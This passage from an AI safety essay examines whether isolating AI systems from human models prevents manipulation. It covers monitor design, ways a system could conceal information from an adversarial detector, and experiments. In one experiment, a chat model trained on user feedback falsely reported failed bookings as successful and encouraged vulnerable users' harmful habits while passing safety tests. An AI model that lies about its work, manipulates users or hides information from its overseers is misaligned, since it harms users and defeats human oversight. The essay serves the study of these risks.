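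As with the experiments on approval, there is no comparison with an equally capable model that had not learned from human writing. Such a model could not answer questions about husbands or world domination. After fine-tuning it on insecure code, researchers would have to measure harmful actions instead, such as deleting files that a task required it to keep.

### Would isolation avert only the worst outcomes?

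A powerful system does not need to know anything about people to kill them. If it tries to solve as many puzzles as possible, it may use all the available land and energy to build computers. A participant in the discussion of reversed signs wrote that an AI without a correct description of human welfare "would just use us for fuel and building material". This contradicts the last row of the earlier table, in which an unrelated objective did no harm on average, because that row assumed a choice among ordinary plans. Plans that solve an extreme number of puzzles are likely to be very bad for people, whether or not the system knows it.

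A system can find things that are dangerous to people even without a human model. A company that made drug-discovery software once had it search for toxic molecules as an experiment. Within six hours, the software had found one of the most potent known chemical weapons, along with many candidates that it rated as even deadlier. It needed information about what is poisonous to people, but not about what they think or want.

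Kumar and Garrabrant's claim is compatible with this. They say that whatever the overall risk of catastrophe from bugs, the very worst outcomes seem more likely with human modelling, because those outcomes depend on information about people. A system would have to know what people hate to deliberately keep them alive to suffer it, whereas an indifferent system might kill everyone without knowing this.

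How much this matters depends on how much worse such an outcome would be than extinction. Suppose a bug has probability p of causing a catastrophe, and a fraction f of these catastrophes are of the worst kind. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and the worst kind as a loss of k, the expected loss is

p[1 + f(k − 1)]

If isolation prevented only the worst kind, so that people died instead of suffering, it would reduce the expected loss to p. With f at one in 1,000, the reduction would be less than 1 per cent if k were 10, about 50 per cent if k were 1,000, and about 91 per cent if k were 10,000. If isolation also raised the risk of extinction, a 1 per cent increase in p would outweigh the benefit if k were 10, but p would have to roughly double to do so if k were 1,000.

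Isolation could also reduce p if a faulty system with less knowledge of people were easier to stop. That is a separate argument, and it depends on how much knowledge a system needs to deceive or manipulate its operators.

### Could knowledge of people help to catch the error?

Leaving out information about people removes one way for an error to do harm, but it may also remove a way to detect the error. If developers tell a transit system to minimise journey times and forget about wheelchair users, a system with no human model would simply remove the lifts, while one with a good human model could first ask whether they meant to make the network inaccessible. Developers probably leave things out of an objective far more often than they reverse its sign, so information about people could prevent many ordinary failures even if it made a few rare ones much worse.

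But the system also has to act on what it notices. An AI with a reversed objective might know that people would object to its plan. If that objective were all that guided it, it would have good reason to keep quiet about the plan. Developers would need to give it some other motive, such as a tendency to treat its stated objective as possibly mistaken and to ask before acting, though a fault could affect that tendency too.

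Developers can use a model's knowledge to repair it, but the experiments so far have had limited success. In the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, steering towards honesty made the model more honest than it was originally, but only reduced misaligned answers from 40.7 per cent to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. Betley and colleagues cite work in which further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples greatly reduced misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* also found what looked like an almost immediate recovery, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training responses. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

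Information about people might be better placed in a separate monitor. In the GPT-2 case, a program that read the reward model's scores before the faulty code changed their sign would have detected the drop and could have stopped the training while the researchers slept. If it had read them after the change, it would have reported that training was going well. For a puzzle solver or a system that designs circuits, developers could give the monitor a human model and train the system without one. They could not have trained GPT-2 that way, because its task was to write what people would like.

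## Why modelling people is thought to be close to manipulating them

A system with a reversed sign in its objective can use its knowledge of people to harm them without trying to influence anyone, but manipulation uses that knowledge more directly. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant list manipulation among the dangers of a faulty system because they consider human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space".

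### Manipulation, persuasion and flattery

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. A workable definition for AI is that a system manipulates someone if it exploits a weakness in their judgement, in a way they would object to if they understood it, and chooses this method because of the effect it predicts.

Suppose an AI has designed a train timetable and an inspector must decide whether to approve it. The AI could show the inspector figures on how well the timetable works when a train breaks down. This is persuasion by reasons, because the figures are relevant to whether the timetable is good, and the inspector would not mind finding out why the AI presented them.

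The AI might also start its report by praising the inspector's expertise, only because training reinforced reports that began with praise. This flattery is learned by accident and requires no prediction about the inspector. But if the AI predicts that this inspector dreads being blamed for delays, and therefore mentions how many passengers a rejection would keep waiting, it is manipulating the inspector. The number may be accurate, but it has no bearing on whether the timetable works.

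These categories can overlap. Flattery becomes manipulation once a system learns which people it works on and uses it only on them. Persuasion by reasons becomes manipulation if the system picks arguments it predicts the listener cannot check.

### A small change to the design

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that a system with an accurate model of people differs only slightly in design from one that uses such a model to manipulate them, so a fault could turn the first into the second.

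Suppose the AI can predict how the inspector will react to any message m, and searches for the best message to send. Two possible objectives are

honest adviser: choose m to maximise P(the verdict is right | m)

manipulator: choose m to maximise P(the verdict is yes | m)

An honest adviser and a manipulator both need to predict how a person will respond and search for a message to send, and their programs might differ by a single line. For example, an AI might advise someone who has to approve or reject a timetable. If the timetable is bad, a plain account of its fault might have a 10 per cent chance of winning approval, and a summary that dwells on the drawbacks of delay might have an 85 per cent chance. The honest adviser sends the plain account, while the manipulator sends the summary. If the timetable is good, both send the most convincing message, because approval is the right verdict.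 Developers who tested the AI only on good timetables could not tell which objective it had.

Even the first objective does not always reward honesty, because the "honest" adviser would frighten the inspector if that were the surest way to get a bad timetable rejected.

Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good psychological model would help a system do anything its operators might disapprove of, including hiding its activities or breaking into supposedly secure computers. The system could work out what mistakes people might make and which loopholes they might miss. Without such a model, it would have to learn by trial and error, and a failed attempt could alert its operators.

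Even if two designs are close, an accidental change from one to the other may still be unlikely, because most random changes to a complicated program just break it. A system that predicts people but never searches for messages to send them is also further from manipulation than the AI in the example. The claim is more worrying for systems trained on human approval, because training favours changes that raise approval rather than making changes at random, and some of those changes may lead towards manipulation.

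### What an overseer can tell apart

By 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for concern had changed. He told Shah that he still thought a system that models people could easily turn into one that manipulates them, but he was more worried that an overseer examining the system's internal workings might be unable to tell which kind it was. He noted that this argument was missing from the 2019 post.

Honest explanation and manipulation require much of the same thinking. A good teacher considers what a pupil believes, predicts how the pupil will react to an example, and picks the example that will work. A swindler does the same with a victim, and someone who could see every step of both might find that they differ only in purpose.

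Garrabrant therefore suggested ruling out all thought about people, manipulative or not. He guessed that after twenty years of serious effort, researchers might be able to tell whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or about people. He was not hopeful that they could tell whether its thoughts about people were manipulative.

As an invented example, suppose an automatic monitor examines 100,000 episodes of a system's thinking, of which 100 are forbidden. In the first case, the system works on physics and the monitor looks for any thought about people. It catches 99 per cent of the forbidden episodes and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. In the second case, the system thinks about people all the time and the monitor looks for manipulation. It catches 60 per cent of the forbidden episodes and raises a false alarm on 40 per cent of the others.

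| What the monitor looks for | Forbidden episodes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any thought about people | 99 of 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Manipulative thought about people | 60 of 100 | 39,960 | 0.15% |

Developers could investigate about 1,100 alarms, one in eleven of them real, but they would probably ignore 40,000 alarms of which 60 were real. The stricter rule is easier to enforce because it forbids more, but it also forbids all honest and useful thinking about people, so it suits only tasks that don't require such thinking.

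The stricter rule may still be too narrow. A listener pointed out that a system could attack whoever was running its sandbox without knowing they were human, as long as it understood agents in general. Garrabrant was also worried about systems thinking about agents, though less than about systems thinking about people. Shah agreed that a rule of this kind should probably cover thinking about agents, but Garrabrant was unsure whether a system could solve very hard problems without it.

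Watching what a system does, instead of how it thinks, leaves a similar problem. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may sometimes have to hide information from them, so hiding information is not a reliable sign of manipulation. For instance, if the person makes more mistakes when shown every detail, the assistant may leave some out to make the decision easier. It may also limit what the person sees to find out what they prefer, though it no longer needs to if they can tell it directly.

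Emmons and colleagues call this interference and distinguish it from deception. A person who knows how the assistant behaves can allow for interference, so it makes them less certain about the world but not systematically wrong. An overseer who catches a system leaving out a fact therefore needs to know why the system left it out and whether the person could have allowed for the omission.

### Shah's reply

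Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee the closer its task comes to manipulation, but he was more hopeful that oversight would work. Developers could train a system on cases designed to provoke bad behaviour, look inside the network for concepts connected with deception, or test what the system would have done in other circumstances. Garrabrant classed all of these as transparency, and suggested that he and Shah might disagree mainly about how well transparency would work.

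As the invented figures illustrate, if the monitor could recognise manipulation as reliably as it recognises thoughts about people, there would be little reason to forbid honest thoughts along with manipulative ones. Shah expected the two kinds of monitoring to be closer in difficulty than Garrabrant did, but neither had measurements.

Shah thought the task largely determines how much a system models people, so he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He regarded this as mostly separate from technical safety research.

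If Shah is right, Garrabrant's rule is easiest to follow for the systems least likely to break it. The rule still has a use in a physics system, where thoughts about people would be rare and unexpected, so a monitor that found some would give developers a good reason to stop and investigate. But the rule doesn't help developers of an assistant that has to talk to people.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

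In late 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al.) showed that training on user feedback could readily produce manipulation. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models, and these simulated users rated its replies. In each round of training, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

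Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to hear it to keep drinking, gambling or stealing.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

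If a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else, it raises expected approval only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When 2 per cent of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so targeting them requires a clue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. In this experiment, the user's profile provided a very good clue by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

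Williams and colleagues wondered whether this made the task too easy, so they tested other clues on a population in which half the users were gameable. In one version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, and the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. In another version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and learned this faster than when the profiles described gameable users as gullible.

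The colour result complicates the idea that manipulation comes from a good understanding of people. A link between liking red and rewarding bad advice counts as a human model on a broad definition, because it predicts human approval, but it involves no psychology. The AI may have learned to give one kind of reply to red and another to blue without predicting how the users would feel. This would be closer to flattery learned by accident than to manipulation, but it would harm the users just as much.

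The experiment shows that training can quickly turn a fairly well-behaved system into one that exploits people. This gives the 2019 claim some support, but the training rewarded the harmful behaviour directly, so the result provides little evidence of what a small accidental fault would do. Williams and colleagues also did not compare the system with one that lacked human models. Their users were simulated, and they acknowledged that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Feedback from real users became a practical concern the following spring, with the GPT-4o update.

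### Could overseers detect it?

Williams and colleagues also tested several ways of catching the harmful behaviour, which is relevant to Garrabrant's later argument. The therapy model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training, even as three-quarters of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it made the models look safer on the tests.

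Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged individual conversations and could recognise obvious harms, such as encouragement to steal, but often missed subtler attempts to steer users. With this judge filtering harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

The researchers also had a therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often described a plan to manipulate the user for the user's own benefit. Someone who read this reasoning could have caught some of the manipulation, but Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

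These results suggest that manipulation can be hard to tell from help, at least for a small 2024 model acting as judge. Nobody tested the other half of Garrabrant's comparison, which is whether an overseer could more easily detect that a system is thinking about people at all. The judge also saw only the conversations, whereas Garrabrant had in mind an overseer who could inspect the system's internal workings.

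### What a persuader needs to know

More recently, researchers have studied how much a system needs to know about a person to persuade them. Experiments by Holmov and colleagues and by Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that language models pick up and use information about individual users.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could find out what someone knew and valued and then use it. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew all nine relevant facts about the proposals, while the target was missing four. If the target learned all four, it would choose a proposal the persuader did not want, so the persuader had to reveal certain facts and withhold others to win.

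In the first experiment, the target was a program whose position changed only in response to relevant facts. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did very well when the researchers told it the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to find these out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

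The first result fits Kumar and Garrabrant's view that information about people makes manipulation easier. With the same instructions and the same target, o3 did no better than chance until it knew the target's mental states, and then it succeeded by disclosing facts selectively. But the researchers told o3 to persuade the target in both conditions, so the experiment does not show that knowing more about people makes a system more likely to start manipulating them.

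The results changed when the targets were people. In that case, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether the targets played an assigned role or reported their own beliefs. Its advantage was significant when it had information about the target. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without reasoning about what a particular person thinks, for instance through rhetoric. Newer models may be better at asking the right questions.

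### Persuasion by volume

The largest of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

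In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers then coached the debaters with the AI that had beaten them, and made some of the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as a person. After that, the debaters did as well as the restricted AI. The restriction cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

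The number of claims the AI made predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did, even though the AI appeared to be persuading people with reasons. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, as their sense that the AI had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to rely on information, so the experiment does not show that it chose to overwhelm people. A system would be manipulating people if it learned from experience that they cannot check forty claims in a quarter of an hour, and made that many claims for this reason.

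When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new decision that donors made about four and a half months after the conversation. A short-lived effect could still matter in an audit, because an inspector may need to stay persuaded only until they sign the approval.

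Research on tailoring messages to individuals has given mixed results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a 2025 study by Hackenburg's group, which found only small effects. If general methods work nearly as well, withholding information about an individual inspector will not protect them much, because the system would still know from human writing what tends to convince people.

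Limiting how much and how fast a system can write to its inspectors might do more. This would not change what the system knows about people, but in this experiment it reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of a coached debater. An AI that persuasive could still sway the inspectors who are supposed to check its work.

### How researchers could test for closeness

None of these experiments directly tests either version of the claim. To test the 2019 version, researchers could introduce the same small faults into systems that model people and equally capable systems that do not, then count how often each kind starts to mislead its operators. The work on emergent misalignment comes closest to this test, but it measured misaligned answers in general rather than manipulation, and it had no comparison system.

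Garrabrant's version may be easier to test. The model that learned to target users who like red gives harmful advice to one group and appropriate advice to another, and the researchers know which is which. They could train a classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish the two kinds of advice, and test it with new clues so that it could not simply detect the colour. They could then train a second classifier to distinguish reasoning about people from reasoning about physics, and compare the two classifiers' accuracy. If the second were much more accurate, that would support Garrabrant's argument for ruling out all reasoning about people. If both were accurate, that would support Shah's optimism, though only for a small model with no incentive to disguise its reasoning.

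## Whether a system can be kept from learning about people

Garrabrant's rule against thinking about people is useful only if developers can tell when a system breaks it. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) proposes a stricter requirement, that the system stay independent of human model information altogether, but gives no test for this independence. Without a test, developers could take every precaution they could think of and still not know whether the system met the requirement.

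### Why mutual information does not apply directly

Kumar and Garrabrant use mutual information as their measure, which works for coins because repeated tosses give different results. But there is only one world, and human nature is the same in every training run.

If Y stands for human nature and can take only one value, then p(y) = 1 and p(x, y) = p(x), so every fraction in the formula is 1 and the mutual information is 0 bits. The measure would give this same result for a pocket calculator and for a system with a complete theory of human psychology. To get a meaningful figure, researchers would have to repeat the whole training process in many worlds where people had turned out differently, and see whether the systems differed accordingly.

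They can do something like this for facts that vary from person to person. Suppose developers toss a coin to choose between two panels of inspectors, train a transit system on the chosen panel's verdicts, and repeat this 200 times. If someone can always tell from a system which panel's verdicts it was trained on, each system contains 1 bit of information about the choice. But the two panels probably overlook many of the same faults, and the experiment could not detect what the systems had learned about those.

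A listener at the 2021 conversation between Garrabrant and Shah thought ordinary mutual information was good enough in principle, because random quantum events helped shape human psychology. People could then have turned out differently, so there is a distribution over possible human psychologies, but nobody can sample from it. Garrabrant replied that mutual information was intractable anyway.

### Leaving out what physics explains

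The same listener thought that having any mutual information at all was too low a bar for modelling people. He suggested counting only the information that remains once physics and other background facts are known. The standard formula for this is

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ]

where X is what the system contains, Y is the facts about people, and Z is the background. Suppose gravity is equally likely to be strong or weak, and both the system and people know which it is. X and Y then share 1 bit, but anyone who knows Z can already predict both of them, so the conditional information is 0.

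The answer depends on what the background information Z includes. If Z leaves out geography, a system that has learned where the rivers are will seem to have learned something about people, because people also know where the rivers are. But if Z includes the full history of life on Earth, human psychology follows from it, and the measure is zero whatever the system has learned.

Garrabrant thought the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which he said nobody had invented yet. Ordinary probability theory treats anything that follows from known facts as already known. Real reasoners are more limited, and can know the definition of pi without knowing its thousandth digit. A logical version would presumably measure how much learning one fixed fact helps a limited reasoner guess another, without needing a range of possible worlds.

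### An adversary that looks for facts about people

A more practical approach is to train a second network to look for the information. A comment under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, a 2021 post by Christiano, describes this as a game:

1. The system does its work, which produces internal states.
2. An adversary reads these states and tries to extract the forbidden facts.
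3. Training adjusts the system until the adversary fails.

The adversary must not already know the facts, which is difficult to ensure. The table shows how many of 1,000 yes/no questions about people it might answer correctly.

| What the adversary can read | If it starts out ignorant of people | If it already knows about people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 900 |
| A system that knows nothing about people | 500 | 900 |
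| A system that knows a lot about people | 900 | 900 |

Only the ignorant adversary can distinguish the two systems. But an adversary has to learn what to look for, and the obvious way to teach it is with questions about people and their correct answers. It will then learn those answers, so it will no longer be ignorant. Testing it on new questions helps only if it can't guess their answers from the old ones, which is hard to ensure because facts about people tend to be related.

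Developers could give the adversary too little training or computing power to learn much about people. The system might then hide information about people in a form that such a weak adversary can't read. For example, it could store the answers to yes/no questions about people, but reverse some of them according to a long random key. The stored answers would look like noise to anyone without the key to recover them. Training the system to defeat the adversary rewards this concealment as much as real ignorance.

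Christiano objected more generally that hiding information from an AI is like "security through obscurity", protecting a computer system by hoping attackers won't find out how it works. A capable AI might well deduce facts about people from other things it knows, whereas nobody can deduce a long random key. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people and its own training well, and said he would return to hiding information only if other approaches failed.

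### Removing a concept from a network

Garrabrant compared the task to making credit scores fair. A lender wants a network to predict who will repay a loan without taking race into account. A second network tries to guess each applicant's race from the last layer of the scoring network, and training penalises the scoring network when the guesses are good. In a simple version, the scoring network minimises

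L(repayment) − λ L(race)

where L(repayment) is its own error in predicting repayment, L(race) is the second network's error in guessing race, and λ sets how much the second error matters. Garrabrant wanted something like this for thinking about people, but "much better than that".

It would have to be better because credit scoring is an easier case. Race varies between applicants, so the second network can't do well just by memorising an answer. The lender can also remove race and still have plenty of information about who will repay. A system that designs railway stations, by contrast, needs to know at least how much space a passenger takes up.

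A network may also keep information it no longer seems to use. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a removal method called circuit breaking on language models that had learned biology relevant to weapons. Circuit breaking trains small additions to several of a network's layers. These additions barely change the model's internal activity when it processes harmless text, but when it processes text on the forbidden subject, they push that activity in a direction at right angles to the original, which should scramble the information.

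At first, the method greatly reduced the models' ability to answer questions on the subject. But the protection quickly wore off when the researchers trained the models a little further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Those articles could not have taught the models the knowledge, so much of it must still have been in the network.

### Mind-blindness

One entry in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest used a similar idea to keep the SmartVault's reporter from simulating people, a goal it termed "mind-blindness". Developers would first train a human simulator on purpose, to predict what a person would believe about the vault. They would then train the reporter to answer questions correctly, while a third network, the detector, would predict the simulator's internal activity from the reporter's. The reporter's penalty would increase with the detector's accuracy.

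The entrant argued that a reporter could easily pretend to be bad at predicting people, but that it would be harder for it to simulate a person without leaving traces in its internal activity. The proposal also avoids the problem of having only one world, because what a person believes about the diamond changes from one video to the next.

However, the penalty could also fall on honest reporters. If a person judges 9,900 out of 10,000 videos correctly, a reporter that always answers correctly will agree with the person on 99 per cent of them. A detector could then predict part of the simulator's activity from the reporter's, even though the reporter contains no model of the person.

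The Alignment Research Center gave the entry an honourable mention but objected that, in proposals of this kind, a reporter could disguise its simulation of a person from a detector. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating honestly, even a disguised simulation may be simpler, and training could still favour it.

### Tasks, puzzles and artefacts

Keeping information about people out of a system might be easier than removing it later. But people choose the system's tasks, and that choice alone reveals something about what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant add that puzzles reveal more if their designers adapt them to represent human problems. For example, a puzzle about moving coloured balls through a network might have a surge of balls twice a day because the designer was thinking of commuters.

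Christiano was concerned about artefacts, because the things people make show how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A system that saw only a bus timetable could infer a good deal about when the passengers work and sleep, because buses run most often at about eight in the morning and five in the afternoon, hardly run at night, and are less frequent on two days out of seven.

Knowing when people sleep would do little to help a system predict what an inspector will overlook. But if the system studied records of past transit networks, including faults found after they opened, it could learn what kinds of fault inspectors miss. Developers would therefore have to consider what kind of information leaks as well as how much. Christiano thought a moderate amount of leaked information might be harmless, but it made him uncomfortable because a system could still reuse it to predict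 people's answers.

Some systems learn from almost no human material. A program can master the board game Go by playing against itself, and Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in virtual worlds that another program generates. People still write the rules of these worlds and design the AI that learns in them. Garrabrant did not think it mattered much if ideas about human decision-making had inspired a system's design.

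### Filtering the training data

Developers who do use human writing can try to filter it. In the same study, O'Brien and colleagues did this, again with biology relevant to weapons. They drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents and removed any training document that contained at least two of those terms, which took out 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, they used a less strict filter that passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which put some of them back. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections.

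Measuring what the models did not know was hard because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test, which had four options per question. The researchers therefore removed questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the models never saw the options side by side.

In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not seem to suffer. Even after 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the missing subject, they still did worse on it than an unfiltered model. The best methods that act on a finished model failed after less than a tenth as much training.

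But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put a passage containing the answer before each question, and they did well. A system that had learned nothing about people in training could therefore still learn about its inspectors from their questions and complaints. Shah made the related point that if a very capable system has goals and seeks more resources, it has a reason to study the outside world, including people, and might learn about them quickly.

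### Working out what is missing

Filtering might also fail if a system can reconstruct the missing facts from hints. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then leading language models. In one experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction of "City 50337" from various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. They made the distances slightly inaccurate so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

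No single statement identified the city, but together they showed that it was Paris. After training on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities, the model could often name the city, its country and a typical local food. It did this without writing out any reasoning, so a person reading its output would not have seen it make the inference. In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was or which mathematical function had produced a set of numbers. They were unreliable on more complicated problems, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

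*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes later work in which language models inferred the behaviour their training was teaching them. This is more worrying for isolation, because what training rewards often reflects what the trainers want. A system might infer a lot about its trainers even if nothing in its data describes them.

The Paris experiment is weaker evidence than it may appear, because GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in its original training and only had to connect a new name to it. If developers had removed every mention of Paris from that training data, the distances would have been enough to locate a point on the map, but not to work out what people eat there. A system with no model of humans would have to build one from scratch, which is harder, although it would probably have far more hints.

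### Traits passed through unrelated data

Information can also pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student often came to prefer the same animal. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process images as well as text, including for preferences about faces.

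Developers who want to isolate a system from information about people might train it on thousands of physics problems written by an ordinary language model, after checking that none of the problems mentions people. If traits can pass between models through lists of numbers, they might also pass through these problems despite the check.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The rank of the addition limits how many independent ways it can change the network. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on the instructions that came before each conversation. In one test, a student whose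 instructions named ChatGPT in both training and testing mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers. When they changed the name to Qwen for testing, the rate fell to 0.9 per cent.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, but adjusted the learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) separately for each rank. The effect was then strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose whole network had been trained. Other methods that limit how freely a network can fit its data also strengthened the effect, as did training on more distinct examples. Developers who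 try to prevent such leaks by restricting how a network fits its data, or by training it on more data, could therefore make them worse.

For isolation, it matters most whether the effect needs the teacher and student to be versions of the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted a student as affected if its preference for the animal was stronger than that of every comparison student, none of which had learned from a biased teacher.

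| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise in preference among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore does not need a shared model, but it is much weaker without one. This is fairly reassuring, because an isolated system would not start from the same network as a language model trained on human writing. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies. In the Pythia models, this preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, so much of the signal was in how often each number appeared.

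Natural language seems to carry more between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues describe *phantom transfer*, in which a teacher model with a bias answers everyday requests, and a language model told about the bias removes any answer that seems to show it. Students from a different model family can still pick up the bias from the remaining answers. Later investigators found that people and language models could often spot traces of the bias in those answers, so the filter had missed ordinary clues.

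All these students already knew about owls or cats from human writing, and they acquired only a preference. None of the experiments shows that a system without a human model could gain one from lists of numbers.

### From a few facts to information about people

The success of filtering in biology depended on the subject being narrow. Far more documents reveal something about how people think; even a manual on pumps shows what its author expected readers to misunderstand. Suppose a collection has 500 million documents and a filter catches 99 per cent of those the developers want to remove. If 1,000 documents reveal a particular fact about a virus, 10 will get through. If half the collection reveals something about how people think, 2.5 million will get through, and the developers will have discarded almost half their data.

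O'Brien and colleagues themselves doubt that filtering works for everything. Other researchers found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can suppress precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as scientific facts, but not general tendencies that don't depend on such knowledge.

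Developers could probably filter out the names and past decisions of a system's inspectors, descriptions of how they carry out audits, and much of the research on persuasion. But a system can get a general sense of what people find convincing from nearly everything they write, and the only plausible way to prevent that is to train it without human writing. None of the experiments described here excluded human writing from training.

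The biology study suggests a way to check for a human model that avoids the problem with the adversary. Developers could teach a copy of the system about people and measure how fast it learns. If the copy needs 200 examples to reach a level that a system with no previous contact with people reaches after 10,000, it probably already had a human model. Learning the facts during the test would not spoil the result, because the test measures the speed of learning.

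A more capable system may learn any subject faster, so developers would need to compare how fast it learns about people with how fast it learns about something equally complicated, such as an invented species. Slow learning would be weaker evidence than fast learning, since a better teaching method might reveal knowledge that the first one missed. The developers would have to delete the copy they taught, because it would now contain the human model they were trying to avoid.

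## Whether isolation would remove the two failures

Suppose developers train a system without human writing or feedback, and when they teach a copy of it about people, the copy learns as slowly as a system with no prior knowledge should. According to *Thoughts on Human Models*, this isolation would mitigate both overfitting and perverse use, because a system cannot overfit to or misuse information it does not have. This argument is hard to dispute while the system stays ignorant of people. But the system may learn about them later, and it may fail in similar ways without knowing anything about them.

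### Answers reveal how people see the world

Developers will probably want to question the system about its designs, and training a system to answer questions usually involves having people label some answers. In 2021, Christiano asked whether hiding information about people would stop such training from producing the instrumental policy, in which a system gives whatever answers score well. He concluded that hiding the information would block one route to that policy but leave another open.

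Isolation would block one route to failure, in which training reuses a human model that the system already has. Christiano illustrates this route in *A problem and three ideas* by counting the bits needed to specify each part of a system. In his example, the system's picture of the world takes a trillion bits. An extra part that answers honestly takes 10,000 bits, because it has to put that picture into human language. A part that gives the answer a person would give takes only 1,000, because the picture already contains people who answer questions. Training that favours simple solutions will therefore tend to produce the part that predicts people. If the picture contains no people, that part can no longer be specified in so few bits.

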